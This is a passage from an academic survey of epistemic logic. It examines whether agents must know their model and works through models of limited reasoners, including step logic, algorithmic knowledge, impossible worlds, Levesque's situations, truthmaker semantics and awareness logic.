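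A model can be fully explanatory even if nobody knows the model. The canonical model is fully explanatory because it contains every consistent world, so whenever an agent does not know F, it includes an accessible world where F is false. Artemov points this out but leaves the connection between being fully explanatory and being known informal.

Some economists deny that common knowledge of the model is an assumption at all. Moscati (2007), in *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions*, gives an example with a number from 1 to 6. The number is 1, and Ann cannot tell 1 from 2. Bob cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5, so he knows that the number is at most 4 exactly when it is at most 3. The model identifies a statement with the set of states where it is true, so "the number is at most 3" and "Bob knows that the number is at most 4" count as the same statement. Ann knows the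 first, so she also knows the second, and the modeller does not have to assume that she knows how Bob's information is organized.

Moscati agrees that real knowledge does not work like this, since somebody can know that 17 × 3 is not prime without knowing that 51 is not prime. The two authors therefore have little to disagree about. A modeller who treats K as just an operator on sets needs no further assumption about Ann, but one who uses K to describe what an actual person knows assumes a great deal about her.

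The assumption that agents know the model also conflicts with logics weaker than S5. In *Two Tales of Epistemic Models*, Liu (2019) considers an agent with positive but not negative introspection, in a model with two worlds. In the first world she considers both worlds possible, and in the second she considers only the second possible. Since p is true only in the first world, she does not know p there. But if she knows the model, she can notice that she considers both worlds possible and infer that she is in the first. She then knows p without any new evidence. This cannot happen in S5, where the agent would consider the same worlds possible at every world she considers possible. Philosophers who reject negative introspection therefore have an additional reason not to assume that agents know the model.

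### Muddy children

The muddy children puzzle illustrates both methods. Some children have been playing in the mud, and each can see every forehead except her own. Their father says that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows that her own is muddy. If k children are muddy, no one raises a hand until the kth time he asks, when all k muddy children do.

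Suppose there are two children, Carla and Dan, and both are muddy. The usual solution eliminates worlds:

1. There are four worlds: neither is muddy, only Carla is, only Dan is, or both are. Each child considers possible the two worlds that match the other child's forehead.
2. The father's announcement eliminates the world where neither is muddy.
3. If only Carla were muddy, she would see a clean forehead and raise her hand. If only Dan were muddy, he would do the same. Nobody moves, which eliminates both worlds.
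4. Only the world where both are muddy is left, so both raise their hands when the father asks again.

The solution with sentences doesn't list any worlds. Let c stand for "Carla is muddy" and d for "Dan is muddy", and write K_D for what Dan knows when the father first asks. Three facts are relevant:

- Dan can see Carla's forehead: K_D(c) ∨ K_D(¬c).
- Dan heard the announcement: K_D(c ∨ d).
- Dan did not raise his hand: ¬K_D(d).

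Carla can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose I am clean, so ¬c. Dan cannot know something false, so he does not know c. Since he can see my forehead, he knows ¬c.
2. Dan also knows c ∨ d, and therefore knows d.
3. But he did not know d. So I am not clean.

Dan can reason in the same way about Carla. With two children, the answer depends on each knowing three facts about the other, which is much less than common knowledge of a four-world model. Artemov remarks that the usual solution, strictly speaking, answers a different puzzle, about robots programmed to reason with that model.

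Even so, the usual model is legitimate here. In Artemov's formalization, it is initially common knowledge that each child knows whether each of the others is muddy but not whether she herself is. Adding a list of who is muddy makes the description complete, and the four-world model (2ⁿ worlds for n children) is exact. The proof goes through sentences from simple to complex, showing that the description settles each one as the model does. The important case is a sentence of the form "Carla knows X". When both children are muddy, Carla considers two worlds possible, one where both are muddy and one where only Dan is.

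1. If X is true in both worlds, then by the earlier stages of the proof X follows whether or not Carla is muddy, given that Dan is. Carla knows that Dan is muddy, and the description is common knowledge, so it follows that she knows X.
2. If X is false in the actual world, she does not know X, because knowledge is true.
3. If X is false only in the world where she is clean, then given that Dan is muddy, X implies that she is muddy. If she knew X, she would know that she was muddy, which the description rules out.

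Other distributions of mud work in the same way.

But this formalization assumes that the facts about who can see whom are common knowledge, which the puzzle does not state. If we similarly add to the coin story that it is common knowledge that Alice knows how the coin landed and that Bob does not, the description becomes complete and the students' two-world model is exact. So the two examples differ mainly in how Artemov translated them into sentences, a step that the paper mentions but does not analyse. The students may have pictured Alice and Bob in the same room, each able to see what the other was doing. The advantage of the sentence version is that it states this assumption explicitly, so a reader can question or remove it.

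In a variant of the puzzle, the father announces exactly how many children are muddy. The children need not be ignorant beforehand, so the story leaves out whether they already know if they are muddy. If there are two children, Carla and Dan, and both are muddy, the initial description leaves open whether Carla knows that she is muddy, so it has no exact model. The answer is still easy to derive, because a child who sees as many muddy foreheads as the father announced is clean, and a child who sees one fewer is muddy. After the announcement, it is common knowledge that Carla and Dan are both muddy, so a model with a single world is exact.

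Artemov finds a similar gap in a short version of the Centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. Alice moves first and third, and Bob moves second. Both are rational and averse to risk, but the description does not specify whether either knows this about the other. Alice would stop at her last move. Bob cannot know that she would continue, because she would not, so he stops to avoid the risk. Alice stops at her first move for the same reason. The description has no exact model because it leaves open whether Bob knows what Alice would do, but the argument works either way.

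### Billions of worlds or 900 conditions

Even when an exact model exists, it may be far too large to write out. For 30 muddy children, the model has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 worlds. Describing the same situation by sentences requires one condition for each ordered pair of different children (30 × 29 = 870) and one for each child's ignorance about herself, for a total of 900, or n² for n children. This count treats "it is common knowledge that" as a single phrase. Artemov's formal language has no such phrase and represents common knowledge by an infinite list of sentences that follows a simple pattern.

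Poker has even more possibilities. If four players each receive five cards from a pack of 52, the number of deals is:

2,598,960 × 1,533,939 × 850,668 × 435,897 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴

Each factor is the number of possible hands for one of the four players, dealt in turn from the remaining cards. According to Artemov, the natural description of any one deal is complete, so a single model would be accurate but impractical. In *Axioms for card games*, van Ditmarsch (2000) had already proved a similar result for axioms that describe the players' knowledge after a deal. Every model that satisfies these axioms is bisimilar to the intended one, so no sentence in the language can distinguish the two. Players use a short statement of the rules and never list the deals. Like Pollock's count of worlds, these figures are mainly an objection to explicit lists.

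The canonical model, by contrast, can have too many worlds for any list. With one agent and one basic fact, it has only the four worlds A to D. The 2022 paper gives an infinite figure for this case too, but the 2016 count is right. With two agents, it has continuum-many worlds, as many as there are points on a line. Hart, Heifetz and Samet (1996) give a simple proof in *"Knowing Whether," "Knowing That," and The Cardinality of State Spaces*. For a fact X, we can ask whether agent 1 knows whether X is true, whether agent 2 knows whether agent 1 knows this, and so on for ever. Every infinite pattern of yes and no answers is consistent, and there are continuum-many such patterns.

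The wording "knows whether" matters in this proof, because with "knows that" some answers rule out others. Suppose Adam has taken a phone call, and somebody tells Eve that Adam considers it possible that she knows he took it. Eve can then work out that he took the call, because if he had not, he would have been certain that she did not know he had.

Hart and colleagues conclude that we should be very cautious about saying that agents know such a model. Any language with a finite alphabet has only countably many expressions, so most of the worlds in the model cannot have names.

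### Omniscience survives

Artemov's approach removes the requirement that agents know the model. Each model of Γ still makes some sentences true that do not follow from Γ, but these differ between models, and Artemov accepts only what is true in all of them. This does not remove logical omniscience, which all Kripke models share. Artemov keeps S5 throughout, and by repeated necessitation its theorems are common knowledge. For example, Bob knows that Alice is a perfect reasoner even if he does not know whether she looked at the coin.

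The realizability assumption is no easier to avoid when a situation is described by sentences. An incomplete description can leave open whether Ava's second card is red or black, but it can't allow for a green joker if the language has no word for one.

One of Artemov's examples is a student who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic but not some theorem F that nobody has proved yet. Artemov suggests that an epistemic model can represent this student and a Kripke model cannot, because F can be true at every world of an epistemic model and still be unknown. Whether this works depends on the status of "A implies F", where A is the conjunction of the axioms that a proof of F would use.

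- Propositional S5 treats A and F as unanalysed facts, so it does not contain the implication. A world with A true and F false is then consistent by the standards of the logic, and an ordinary Kripke model can represent the student.
- If one strengthens the logic until "A implies F" is a theorem, the student knows it by necessitation, and since she knows A, she knows F by distribution. Her supposed state is inconsistent, so it cannot belong to an epistemic model either.
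- A modeller can instead add "A implies F" to the description as something true that the student need not know. Her state is then consistent, and the epistemic model can leave out every world where the implication is false.

The example works only if the modeller takes the last option, which treats a logical relation as an ordinary fact, like how a coin landed. The student still knows everything that S5 allows her to derive from what she knows. The modeller has only made this one proof unavailable to her, and would have to do the same separately for every other theorem she has not worked out. Artemov also uses epistemic models for an agent who has never considered some condition, which is a separate problem.

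Artemov still recommends using Kripke models to build epistemic models, a method he calls scaffolding. It works because every epistemic model is part of some Kripke model. For instance, to define world B on its own, one draws the Kripke model with B and C, which fixes everything the agent knows and does not know at B, and then deletes C. Some epistemic models with a single world need an infinite Kripke model as scaffolding.

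In *Rebuilding Epistemic Logic*, Artemov compares the habit of treating a model as if it were a theory to mathematical logic before Gödel. Yet logicians with this habit often get the right answers. According to the 2022 paper, this is because they avoid relying on features of a model that the story does not support, much as a geometer draws one particular triangle but uses only the postulates in the proof.

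## Knowledge as what an agent has derived or can compute

A student may know the axioms of arithmetic but not some theorem because she has not derived it. Since the 1980s, logicians and computer scientists have built models on this idea. In these models, an agent knows a sentence if she has derived it or could derive it with the time and other resources she has.

### Incomplete rules and inferences that take time

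In the deduction model, which Kurt Konolige published in 1986, an agent has a base of sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes every sentence it can derive from the base using those rules. The rules need not be complete (strong enough to derive every logical consequence). Suppose the base contains "If it has rained, the street is wet" and "The street is not wet". An agent whose only rule is modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", infer q) cannot derive that it hasn't rained, so it does not believe this. If it also had modus tollens (from "if p then q" and "not q", infer "not p"), it would.

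The modeller can therefore control which kinds of inference an agent makes, but not how many. An agent with modus ponens believes the last sentence of a million-step chain just as it believes the first. Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, objects that no real agent reliably knows everything that even a very weak set of rules would let it derive. But if the modeller weakens the rules further, they can conclude hardly anything from what an agent knows. Duc describes this as a dilemma between logical omniscience and logical ignorance.

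Step logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis introduced in 1986, adds a clock. Later versions go by the name of active logic. Each inference takes one tick, and only sentences the agent already has can serve as premises for the next tick:

- At tick 0 the agent has p, p → q and q → r.
- At tick 1 it also has q.
- At tick 2 it also has r.

The agent does not know r before tick 2, and a proof with a million successive steps takes a million ticks. The agent can also have beliefs about the current time, which matters when it plans for a deadline that gets closer as it thinks.

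But a single tick can require a great deal of computation if the agent draws every conclusion it can reach in one step. Suppose it may join any two sentences with "and", in either order, including a sentence with itself. Ten sentences then yield 100 conjunctions after one tick, 12,100 after two and more than 146 million after three. Duc also considers a rule by which anyone who knows "p and q" at one moment knows p at the next, but rejects it as too strong because people often fail to draw available conclusions.

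Duc's own principle is that an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference will know the conclusion if she thinks hard enough. The logic has an operator ⟨F⟩, which means "after some course of thought". In place of the distribution principle, it has:

K(p) ∧ K(p → q) → ⟨F⟩K(q)

Take an agent who knows the single sentence "p, and if p then q". In standard epistemic logic she automatically knows "p and q". In Duc's logic she has to work for it:

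1. She splits the sentence into p and "if p then q".
2. She infers q by modus ponens.
3. She joins p and q.

Duc proves that such an agent need not know any logical truths at a given moment, and can even know "p and q" without knowing p. But for every theorem p of propositional logic, ⟨F⟩K(p) is also a theorem, so she can work out each one. The argument assumes that she remembers her premises while she thinks. Duc makes this an axiom, but only for sentences that her thinking cannot make false. This excludes "I do not know q", because she may discover q along the way. Duc drops negative introspection for the same reason.

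The weakness of ⟨F⟩ is that it sets no limit on how long the course of thought can be. A teacher who knows only that a student would eventually find a proof cannot predict whether she will find it before the exam ends.

### Asking an algorithm

In 1994 Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi replaced the rules with an arbitrary algorithm. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, give a version in which each agent has a knowledge algorithm. Its input includes a sentence and the agent's local state, and it always halts with "Yes", "No" or "?". The model keeps K for implicit knowledge and adds an operator X for explicit knowledge:

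X(p) is true at world w if and only if the agent's algorithm returns "Yes" for p at w.

"No" means the algorithm has determined that the agent does not know p, and "?" means it could not determine whether the agent knows p. In both cases X(p) is false.

Nothing in this definition prevents an algorithm from returning "Yes" at random. Halpern and Pucella therefore define a **sound** algorithm as one that meets two conditions at every world of the model and for every sentence p:

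- It returns "Yes" only if K(p) is true.
- It returns "No" only if K(p) is false.

A sound algorithm may return "?" at any time.

Suppose Nina and Omar are each given the number 8,633 and asked whether it is composite, meaning that it is a product of two smaller whole numbers. It is, since 8,633 = 89 × 97. In every world that either of them considers possible, the number is 8,633 and hence composite, so both implicitly know that it is composite. Nina tries every divisor from 2 to 50, and Omar tries every divisor from 2 to 92. Each answers "Yes" on finding one that works.

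| Number | Smallest divisor above 1 | Nina (up to 50) | Omar (up to 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,633 | 89 | ? | Yes |
| 8,635 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 8,641 | 8,641 (it is prime) | ? | No |

Omar can answer "No" for 8,641 because every composite number has a divisor no larger than its square root, and the square roots of these numbers are all just below 93. If Nina answered "No" for 8,633, her algorithm would be unsound, because she implicitly knows that the number is composite. If she answers "?" instead, both algorithms are sound, but only Omar has explicit knowledge. Nina could gain it by doing more divisions, without any more information about the number.

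The shortest proof that 8,633 is composite is a single multiplication, but Omar needs 88 divisions to find it. Conversely, an agent may instantly recall a conclusion whose derivation is very long. The length of a proof is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent to reach the conclusion. In *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, Soysal (2023) makes this objection to theories that count inference steps.

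Petra can do better than Omar with a randomized test by Michael Rabin, which Halpern and Pucella use as an example. The test can show her that 8,633 is composite without finding a divisor. She picks a random number smaller than 8,633 and does a quick calculation with it. If the number being tested is composite, at least half of the possible choices reveal this, and if it is prime, none of them does. The probability that ten independent tries all miss a composite number is therefore at most 1 in 1,024.

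Her "Yes" to "Is it composite?" is sound, but her "Yes" to "Is it prime?" is not, because she gives it when the test has found nothing, and a composite number sometimes passes. Halpern and Pucella treat a "Yes" to "Is it prime?" as evidence, and they point out that the probability that the number is prime also depends on how probable this was before the test. If only one number in a thousand were prime and half of the composite numbers passed, a number that passed once would still almost certainly be composite.

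This approach has a practical use in computer security. By the rule for K, an eavesdropper who has intercepted an encrypted message knows what it contains, because the contents are part of a message in her local state. That would make encryption pointless. Halpern and Pucella instead give her an algorithm that takes messages apart and decrypts them with whatever keys she has or can extract. If she can open a message that contains the key to another intercepted message, she can read both. When the algorithm can't extract a message's contents, it returns "?". They also prove that guessing keys hardly helps. For example, if the messages use ten keys out of a billion possible ones and she makes 1,000 random guesses, her chance of reading a message she couldn't otherwise read is below 0.002%.

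None of these agents has to survey a set of possible worlds, so an agent can have algorithmic knowledge without knowing the model. The modeller still needs the model to define soundness, and a sound algorithm can be wrong if the model leaves out the actual world. For example, an algorithm that returns "Yes" for "Ava's second card is red or black" is sound in the four-world model of her cards, but wrong if the card is a green joker.

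The 1994 definition also puts no limit on running time, although Halpern, Moses and Vardi mention that one could add a limit. By that definition, someone who would need billions of years to factor a number by trial division already knows it is composite. According to Soysal, Duc dealt with this in 2001 by attaching a time to each claim of knowledge. Kⁿ(p) means the agent, if asked about p, can reliably derive the answer "yes" within n units of time. If Omar does one division per second, K⁸⁸ holds for "8,633 is composite" and K⁸⁷ does not.

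Duc assumed that an agent falls back on a general theorem prover when its special methods fail, so knowing something always involves being able to prove it. Soysal thinks this is too strict, since a person can know a theorem because an expert told her.

### Budgets for inference, nesting and evidence

Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, keeps Duc's focus on single inferences but tracks the mental effort each one takes. An agent can make an inference only if its rule is available to her and she has enough capacity left for it. Suppose she has five units of capacity, modus ponens uses two and modus tollens uses three. She can use each rule once, or modus ponens twice, but not three times. Two inferences of the same length can therefore differ in difficulty, which fits the finding in psychology that people make more mistakes with modus tollens.

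Solaki draws on experiments about reasoning and argues that standards of rationality should be achievable for limited reasoners. Solaki applies the same approach to groups. Logicians usually credit a group with knowing whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge, but Solaki also accounts for the effort of communicating and drawing the conclusions.

Agents can also be limited in how deeply they reason about one another's knowledge. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) extends S5 with agents who can reason only up to a certain modal depth, the number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. "Carla is muddy" has depth 0, and "Dan knows that Carla is muddy" has depth 1. In the muddy children puzzle with two muddy children, Carla has to reason about what Dan knows. With three, each child has to reason about what a second child knows about what the third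 knows. The logic also lets the children reason about one another's depth limits, and Arthaud and Rinard prove upper and lower bounds on how much the children must know about these limits to solve the puzzle. The limit applies only to nesting, so it would not help to describe Nina, because "8,633 is composite" contains no knowledge operator.

In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) present a model that specifies which resources are enough to obtain each piece of evidence. The modeller chooses how these requirements combine, because this varies from case to case. If a device outputs a sequence of 0s and 1s, an observer who wants to know the third and fifth digits has to wait for five digits, the same as for the fifth alone. But a robot that explores one route of three metres and another of five has to travel eight metres. The resources do not have to be numbers.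 In a database, for example, they can be security clearances.

Majer and colleagues define justification using two budgets, one for the agent and one for a critic. A belief is justified if the agent can obtain supporting evidence within its budget, and if this evidence is consistent with every self-consistent piece of evidence obtainable within the critic's budget. For knowledge, the supporting evidence must also be true. If both budgets are very small, a false claim can count as justified because neither the agent nor the critic can obtain the evidence that refutes it. Majer and colleagues give the spread of unsubstantiated claims on social networks as an example.

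Inference, however, has no cost in this model. An agent whose budget covers reading the number 8,633 also knows that it is composite. Majer and colleagues do allow logical truths to have a cost, and mention hard mathematical proofs as a reason. But their model represents every logical truth by the same set, the set of all states, so the hardest theorem costs exactly as much as "it is raining or it is not raining". The budget therefore describes an agent with limited access to information, which is not Nina's problem.

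### What an agent can easily compute

In Duc's and Solaki's logics, an agent comes to know a conclusion by inferring it. Soysal argues that people often believe a conclusion before they infer it. Like the driver who had never compared a moose with a golf ball, people believe many things they have not considered. One of Soysal's examples is Ola, who has never thought about the number 19,822 but can immediately say what you get by adding 2. If a belief is a disposition to act, as Stalnaker holds, Ola already has the relevant disposition, even though using it takes a short calculation.

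Soysal's model turns this into a definition, in which ε is a short period, typically a few seconds:

- An agent believes p if and only if her algorithm returns "Yes" for p within time ε.
- She knows p if and only if, in addition, her algorithm is veridical about p, which means that it returns "Yes" only if p is true and "No" only if p is not true.

This condition is weaker than soundness, because it concerns only the agent's own world, not every world she considers possible. Soysal regards it as a minimum. One could also require, for example, that the same algorithm be right in similar situations, to rule out lucky guesses. The model still treats knowledge as truth in every accessible world, but it includes impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail.

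Omar does one division per second, so he does not believe that 8,633 is composite until he has worked it out. A computer that runs the same algorithm a million times faster does believe it. Ola knows that 38,624 is composite without having considered the question, because the number ends in 4.

Soysal also wants the account to cover abilities such as catching a ball without computing its path. So an algorithm's output can be an answer to a question or behaviour that would satisfy the agent's desires if p were true. A player who would have to calculate for three hours doesn't know where the ball will land.

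The modeller can describe competent reasoners by adding constraints on the algorithm. One such constraint is that an agent who needs i seconds to answer "Yes" to p and j seconds for q needs at most i + j + k seconds for "p and q", where k is small. Suppose that the time limit ε is five seconds and that p and q take her three seconds each. She believes p and she believes q, but she may need seven seconds for "p and q", in which case she does not yet believe it. Soysal accepts this result. Because the times add up, a series of easy steps also need not lead to an easy conclusion.

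### Where the algorithm comes from

Nina, Omar and Petra have the same information about 8,633 and differ only in their algorithms. The definition of algorithmic knowledge does not favour any of them, and soundness does not narrow the choice much, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, acknowledge that a modeller who uses an algorithm has to explain where it comes from. They also repeat the criticism that simply listing the sentences an agent knows represents knowledge without helping anyone discover its properties. An algorithm can also amount to a list, if it returns "Yes" for certain sentences and "?" for all others.

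But "try every divisor up to 50" is a single short instruction, not a list, and it predicts Nina's answer for every number, including those nobody has asked her about. It also explains why she succeeds with 8,635 and fails with 8,633, whereas Elga and Rayo's access table would need a separate entry for each. So the account explains an agent's answers only if the modeller can identify the algorithm independently of those answers. This is easy for a computer program, because the modeller can read the code. The eavesdropper's algorithm is also well motivated, since it follows a standard description of what an attacker can do without breaking the encryption. For people, psychologists have to infer the algorithm from mistakes and response times, and they risk adjusting it until it fits whatever the person said.

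The word "easily" is less of a problem. Soysal concedes that no sharp line separates what an agent can easily compute from what she can't, but replies, following Stalnaker, that we draw the line in different places for different purposes. This seems right about the ordinary word "know", which we apply more strictly in a timed quiz than in a relaxed conversation. When a decision has a deadline, the modeller can use the deadline as the threshold. For example, the offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 has a ten-second limit. Somebody who tries divisors in order from 2 reaches the factor 181 on the 180th division, so she would have to do 18 divisions per second to win.

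## Impossible worlds, partial situations and limited awareness

A modeller can describe Nina's ignorance about 8,633 without mentioning her algorithm by including inconsistent or incomplete worlds among those she cannot rule out. She still knows whatever is true at all of those worlds. Alternatively, the modeller can keep ordinary worlds and add the condition that nobody knows anything about a matter they have never considered.

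### Worlds where logic fails

Hintikka proposed the most direct change in 1975. Jago, in *Imagine the Possibilities*, presents Hintikka's argument as four claims that cannot all be true. Applied to knowledge, they are:

1. An agent knows p exactly when p is true at every world she cannot rule out.
2. Some agents know p but do not know q, although q follows logically from p.
3. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true at every possible world.
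4. Every world that an agent cannot rule out is logically possible.

The second claim is hard to deny. In 1986 Andrew Wiles heard that Ken Ribet had linked Fermat's Last Theorem to the Taniyama–Shimura hypothesis. Wiles later said that the news "electrified" him and changed the course of his life. But the link is a mathematical truth, which holds in every possible world, so on the standard account he had nothing to learn. Hintikka gave up the fourth claim instead. He argued that people who do not follow up every consequence of what they know have to take seriously some options that only look possible.

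Veikko Rantala turned this idea into a formal model in 1982. The model has possible worlds, where "not", "and" and "or" work as usual, and impossible worlds, where the modeller decides directly which sentences are true. At an impossible world, "p and q" can be true while p is false. K(p) is true at a possible world if p is true at every accessible world of either kind. Logical truth depends only on the possible worlds, so the modeller still reasons about the agent in classical logic.

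A single impossible world is enough to describe Nina:

1. At the actual world, "the number is 8,633" and "8,633 is composite" are both true.
2. Add an impossible world, accessible from the actual one, where "the number is 8,633" is true and "8,633 is composite" is false.
3. The first sentence is true at both worlds, so Nina knows it.
4. The second is false at the impossible world, so she does not know it.

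If Nina keeps dividing and reaches 89, the modeller deletes the impossible world. Impossible worlds can also make the two principles fail that no condition on the accessibility relation could remove. Distribution fails if p and "p implies q" are true at every accessible world but q is false at one of them, and necessitation fails if "p or not p" is false at an accessible world. What Nina knows is still true, because the actual world is always accessible from itself.

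But Nina cannot know this model. If she could examine it and tell which world was impossible, she would rule that world out and conclude that 8,633 is composite.

The main objection is that impossible worlds can be arbitrary. For any list of true sentences, we can add an impossible world where exactly those sentences are true. If the agent can rule out every world except that one and the actual one, she knows exactly the sentences on the list. The worlds then add nothing to the list. Another objection is that these models violate compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts in a uniform way, because "and" follows its normal rule at some worlds and no rule at others.

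A defender of impossible worlds can reply that only worlds that seem possible to the agent should count. But it is hard to say which worlds those are, and Jens Christian Bjerring has proved that one natural restriction brings logical omniscience back. Soysal's model uses the agent's algorithm to select them. Jago thinks that weakening the logic of each world is misguided and looks for a psychological account of what an agent finds possible.

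### Situations with gaps and contradictions

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, gives the beliefs an agent actually holds a separate logic, which allows contradictions but keeps fixed rules for "and", "or" and "not". It replaces worlds with situations, each of which can support p, not-p, both or neither. A situation supports "p and q" if it supports both p and q, and it supports "p or q" if it supports at least one of them. Negations follow matching rules, so a situation supports "not (p and q)" if it supports not-p or supports not-q. An agent explicitly believes p if every situation she considers possible supports p.

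Suppose Rosa believes that it has rained (p) and that either it has not rained or the street is wet (not-p or q). She has not concluded that the street is wet. One of the situations she considers possible supports both p and not-p, but neither q nor not-q.

1. This situation supports p.
2. It supports "not-p or q", because it supports not-p.
3. It does not support q.
4. If all her other situations support p and q, then every situation supports both of her beliefs, but not every situation supports q. So she does not believe q.

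In an ordinary world where p is true, not-p is false, so "not-p or q" is true only if q is true. A situation can also have a gap, supporting neither q nor not-q. It then does not support "q or not-q" either, so Rosa need not believe every logical truth.

But any situation that supports both of Rosa's beliefs without supporting q must support both p and not-p. The model therefore represents her as considering it possible that it both has and has not rained. This is an odd description of her, because she may be clear about whether it rained and just not have put her two beliefs together.

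Levesque's logic has a computational advantage for sentences in conjunctive normal form. A sentence in this form is a string of clauses joined by "and". Each clause consists of basic facts or their negations, joined by "or". Suppose a program's beliefs are a sentence α in this form, and somebody asks whether it also believes β, which has the same form. The answer is yes exactly when each clause of β contains every part of some clause of α. The proof is short:

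1. Suppose a clause C of β contains a clause of α. Any situation that supports α supports some part of that smaller clause. This part also occurs in C, so the situation supports C.
2. Suppose C contains no clause of α. Take the situation that supports every basic fact and every negated basic fact except those in C. Each clause of α has a part outside C, so the situation supports α. It does not support C.

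Rosa's beliefs have the clauses "p" and "not-p or q". The clause "q" contains neither of them, so she need not believe q. "Not-p or q or r" contains the second, so she believes it. A program can decide whether believing α requires believing β by comparing their clauses in pairs, which takes time at most proportional to the length of α times the length of β. Deciding whether β follows from α in ordinary logic is co-NP-complete, so computer scientists do not expect to find a method that is fast in every case.

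The speed depends on the form of the sentences. The sentence "(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or …" with twenty such pairs fits on a few lines, but in conjunctive normal form it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 clauses, one for each way of choosing one fact from every pair. When sentences can take any form, reasoning in Levesque's logic is as hard as in ordinary logic. To check whether β follows classically from α, one can add "and (p or not-p)" to α and "or (p and not-p)" to β for each basic fact p, then check whether the new β follows from the new α in Levesque's logic. Only situations without gaps or contradictions can support the new α but not the new β, and these behave like ordinary worlds.

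The twenty pairs also illustrate the usual objection to Levesque, that his agents are still perfect reasoners, only in a weaker logic. If Rosa believes the short sentence, she believes all 1,048,576 clauses. If she believes p, she also believes "p or r" for every r, even when r is about something she has never heard of. This may be acceptable for a program whose database is already in the right form, because the program can quickly answer any question in that form, but it is not a realistic account of a person.

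Truth-value gaps can be useful even without contradictions. Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, use them to describe ignorance that excuses an action. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Rik Peels, a father who has no reason to suspect anything gives his daughter chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. On their definition, the father is excusably ignorant that the chocolate is poisoned (p) if p is true but is not true at any other accessible world. At those worlds p can be false, if he believes the chocolate is safe, or neither true nor false, if the question has never occurred to him. If he has heard on the news about a poisoner in the neighbourhood, p is true at some other accessible world and he no longer has a full excuse.

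Warning the father should also remove his excuse, but under the standard rule for public announcements it does not. That rule deletes every world where the announced sentence is not true. In the father's case, it would delete every accessible world except perhaps the actual one, and he would still meet the definition of excusable ignorance. Kubyshkina and colleagues replace this rule with one under which an announcement can make excusable ignorance inexcusable.

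### States as parts of worlds

A situation that supports "the first card is red" may also support many other sentences. The philosopher Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics uses smaller units called states. A state, such as the first card's being red, is part of a way things could be. States are ordered by which is part of which, and any states can be combined into a larger one, called their fusion. Some fusions are impossible, such as one card's being both red and black all over.

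A state is an exact truthmaker for a sentence if it makes the sentence true and every part of it is relevant to the sentence's truth. An exact truthmaker for "A and B" is the fusion of one for A and one for B. An exact truthmaker for A is also one for "A or B". The fusion of "first card red" and "second card black" contains an exact truthmaker for "the first card is red", but is not one itself because the second card is irrelevant.

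Jago (2024), in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics*, represents everything an agent believes by a set of states, D. The agent believes A if two conditions hold:

- Every exact truthmaker for A is part of some state in D.
- Every state in D has an exact truthmaker for A as a part.

The second condition resembles the rule for K, since it requires each of the agent's possibilities to make A true. The first limits her beliefs to the subject matter of D. Jago motivates this limit with Stephen Yablo's example, in which you know that you locked the front door. It follows that any future evidence to the contrary will be misleading, but it seems wrong to conclude that you know this, because your knowledge is about the door, not about evidence.

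Ava's cards illustrate how the two conditions work together. In the possible-worlds model, she knew as soon as she saw the first card that at least one card was red. Suppose instead that D contains only the state "first card red".

1. "At least one card is red" means "the first card is red or the second card is red".
2. "Second card red" is an exact truthmaker for this sentence.
3. It is not part of any state in D, so the first condition fails and Ava does not believe the sentence.

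Now suppose Ava also believes that the second card is red or black. Each state in D then combines "first card red" with one possible colour of the second card. One of these states contains "second card red", and all of them contain "first card red". Both conditions hold, so she believes that at least one card is red without taking any further step.

Jago considers eight principles that logicians have discussed as logical omniscience. Only one holds in the truthmaker approach, namely that an agent believes "A and B" exactly when she believes A and believes B. David Lewis's fragments have nearly the opposite effect, because somebody can believe A in one fragment and B in another without believing both together, but anyone who believes A believes "A or B". Jago suggests combining the two approaches by giving each fragment its own set of states. The rules for "and" and "or" are also the same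 throughout a truthmaker model, unlike in a model with Rantala's impossible worlds.

Even so, the agent's reasoning is perfect within its limits. Jago proves that believing A guarantees believing C exactly when C follows from A in a weak logic called analytic containment, which R. B. Angell introduced. In that logic C cannot contain any basic sentence that is missing from A, so Rosa no longer believes "p or r" just because she believes p. But the usual ways of rearranging "and" and "or" are still valid, and the million clauses contain only basic sentences that appear in the twenty pairs, so she still believes every clause.

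### What an agent has never considered

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Fagin and Halpern proposed a logic in which an agent has to be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. They developed the idea in a 1988 paper of the same title, where they also stressed that failures of omniscience have several sources. Their models keep ordinary possible worlds and give the agent an awareness set of sentences at each world. She explicitly knows p if p is in her awareness set and true at every accessible world. If p is true at every accessible world but is not in her awareness set, she knows it only implicitly.

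Artemov gives an example that fits this definition well. Bob is about to toss a coin, and Ann has a bet on it. She knows that it will land heads or tails, but she has not considered Q, the condition that the stakes are too high for her to play without insurance. Q is true however the coin lands.

A Kripke model that leaves out Q cannot represent what Ann is missing. If the modeller adds worlds where Q is false, the model describes Ann as wondering about Q, and someone who wonders about Q should buy insurance, which Ann does not do. In awareness logic, the modeller can keep two worlds, heads and tails, with Q true at both. Ann's awareness set contains every sentence about how the coin lands or what she knows about it, but no sentence that mentions Q.

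1. Q is true at both worlds, so Ann implicitly knows Q.
2. Q is not in her awareness set, so she does not explicitly know it.
3. "Ann does not know Q" mentions Q, so it is outside her awareness set too. She does not know that she is ignorant.
4. "The coin will land heads or tails" is in her awareness set and true at both worlds, so she explicitly knows it.

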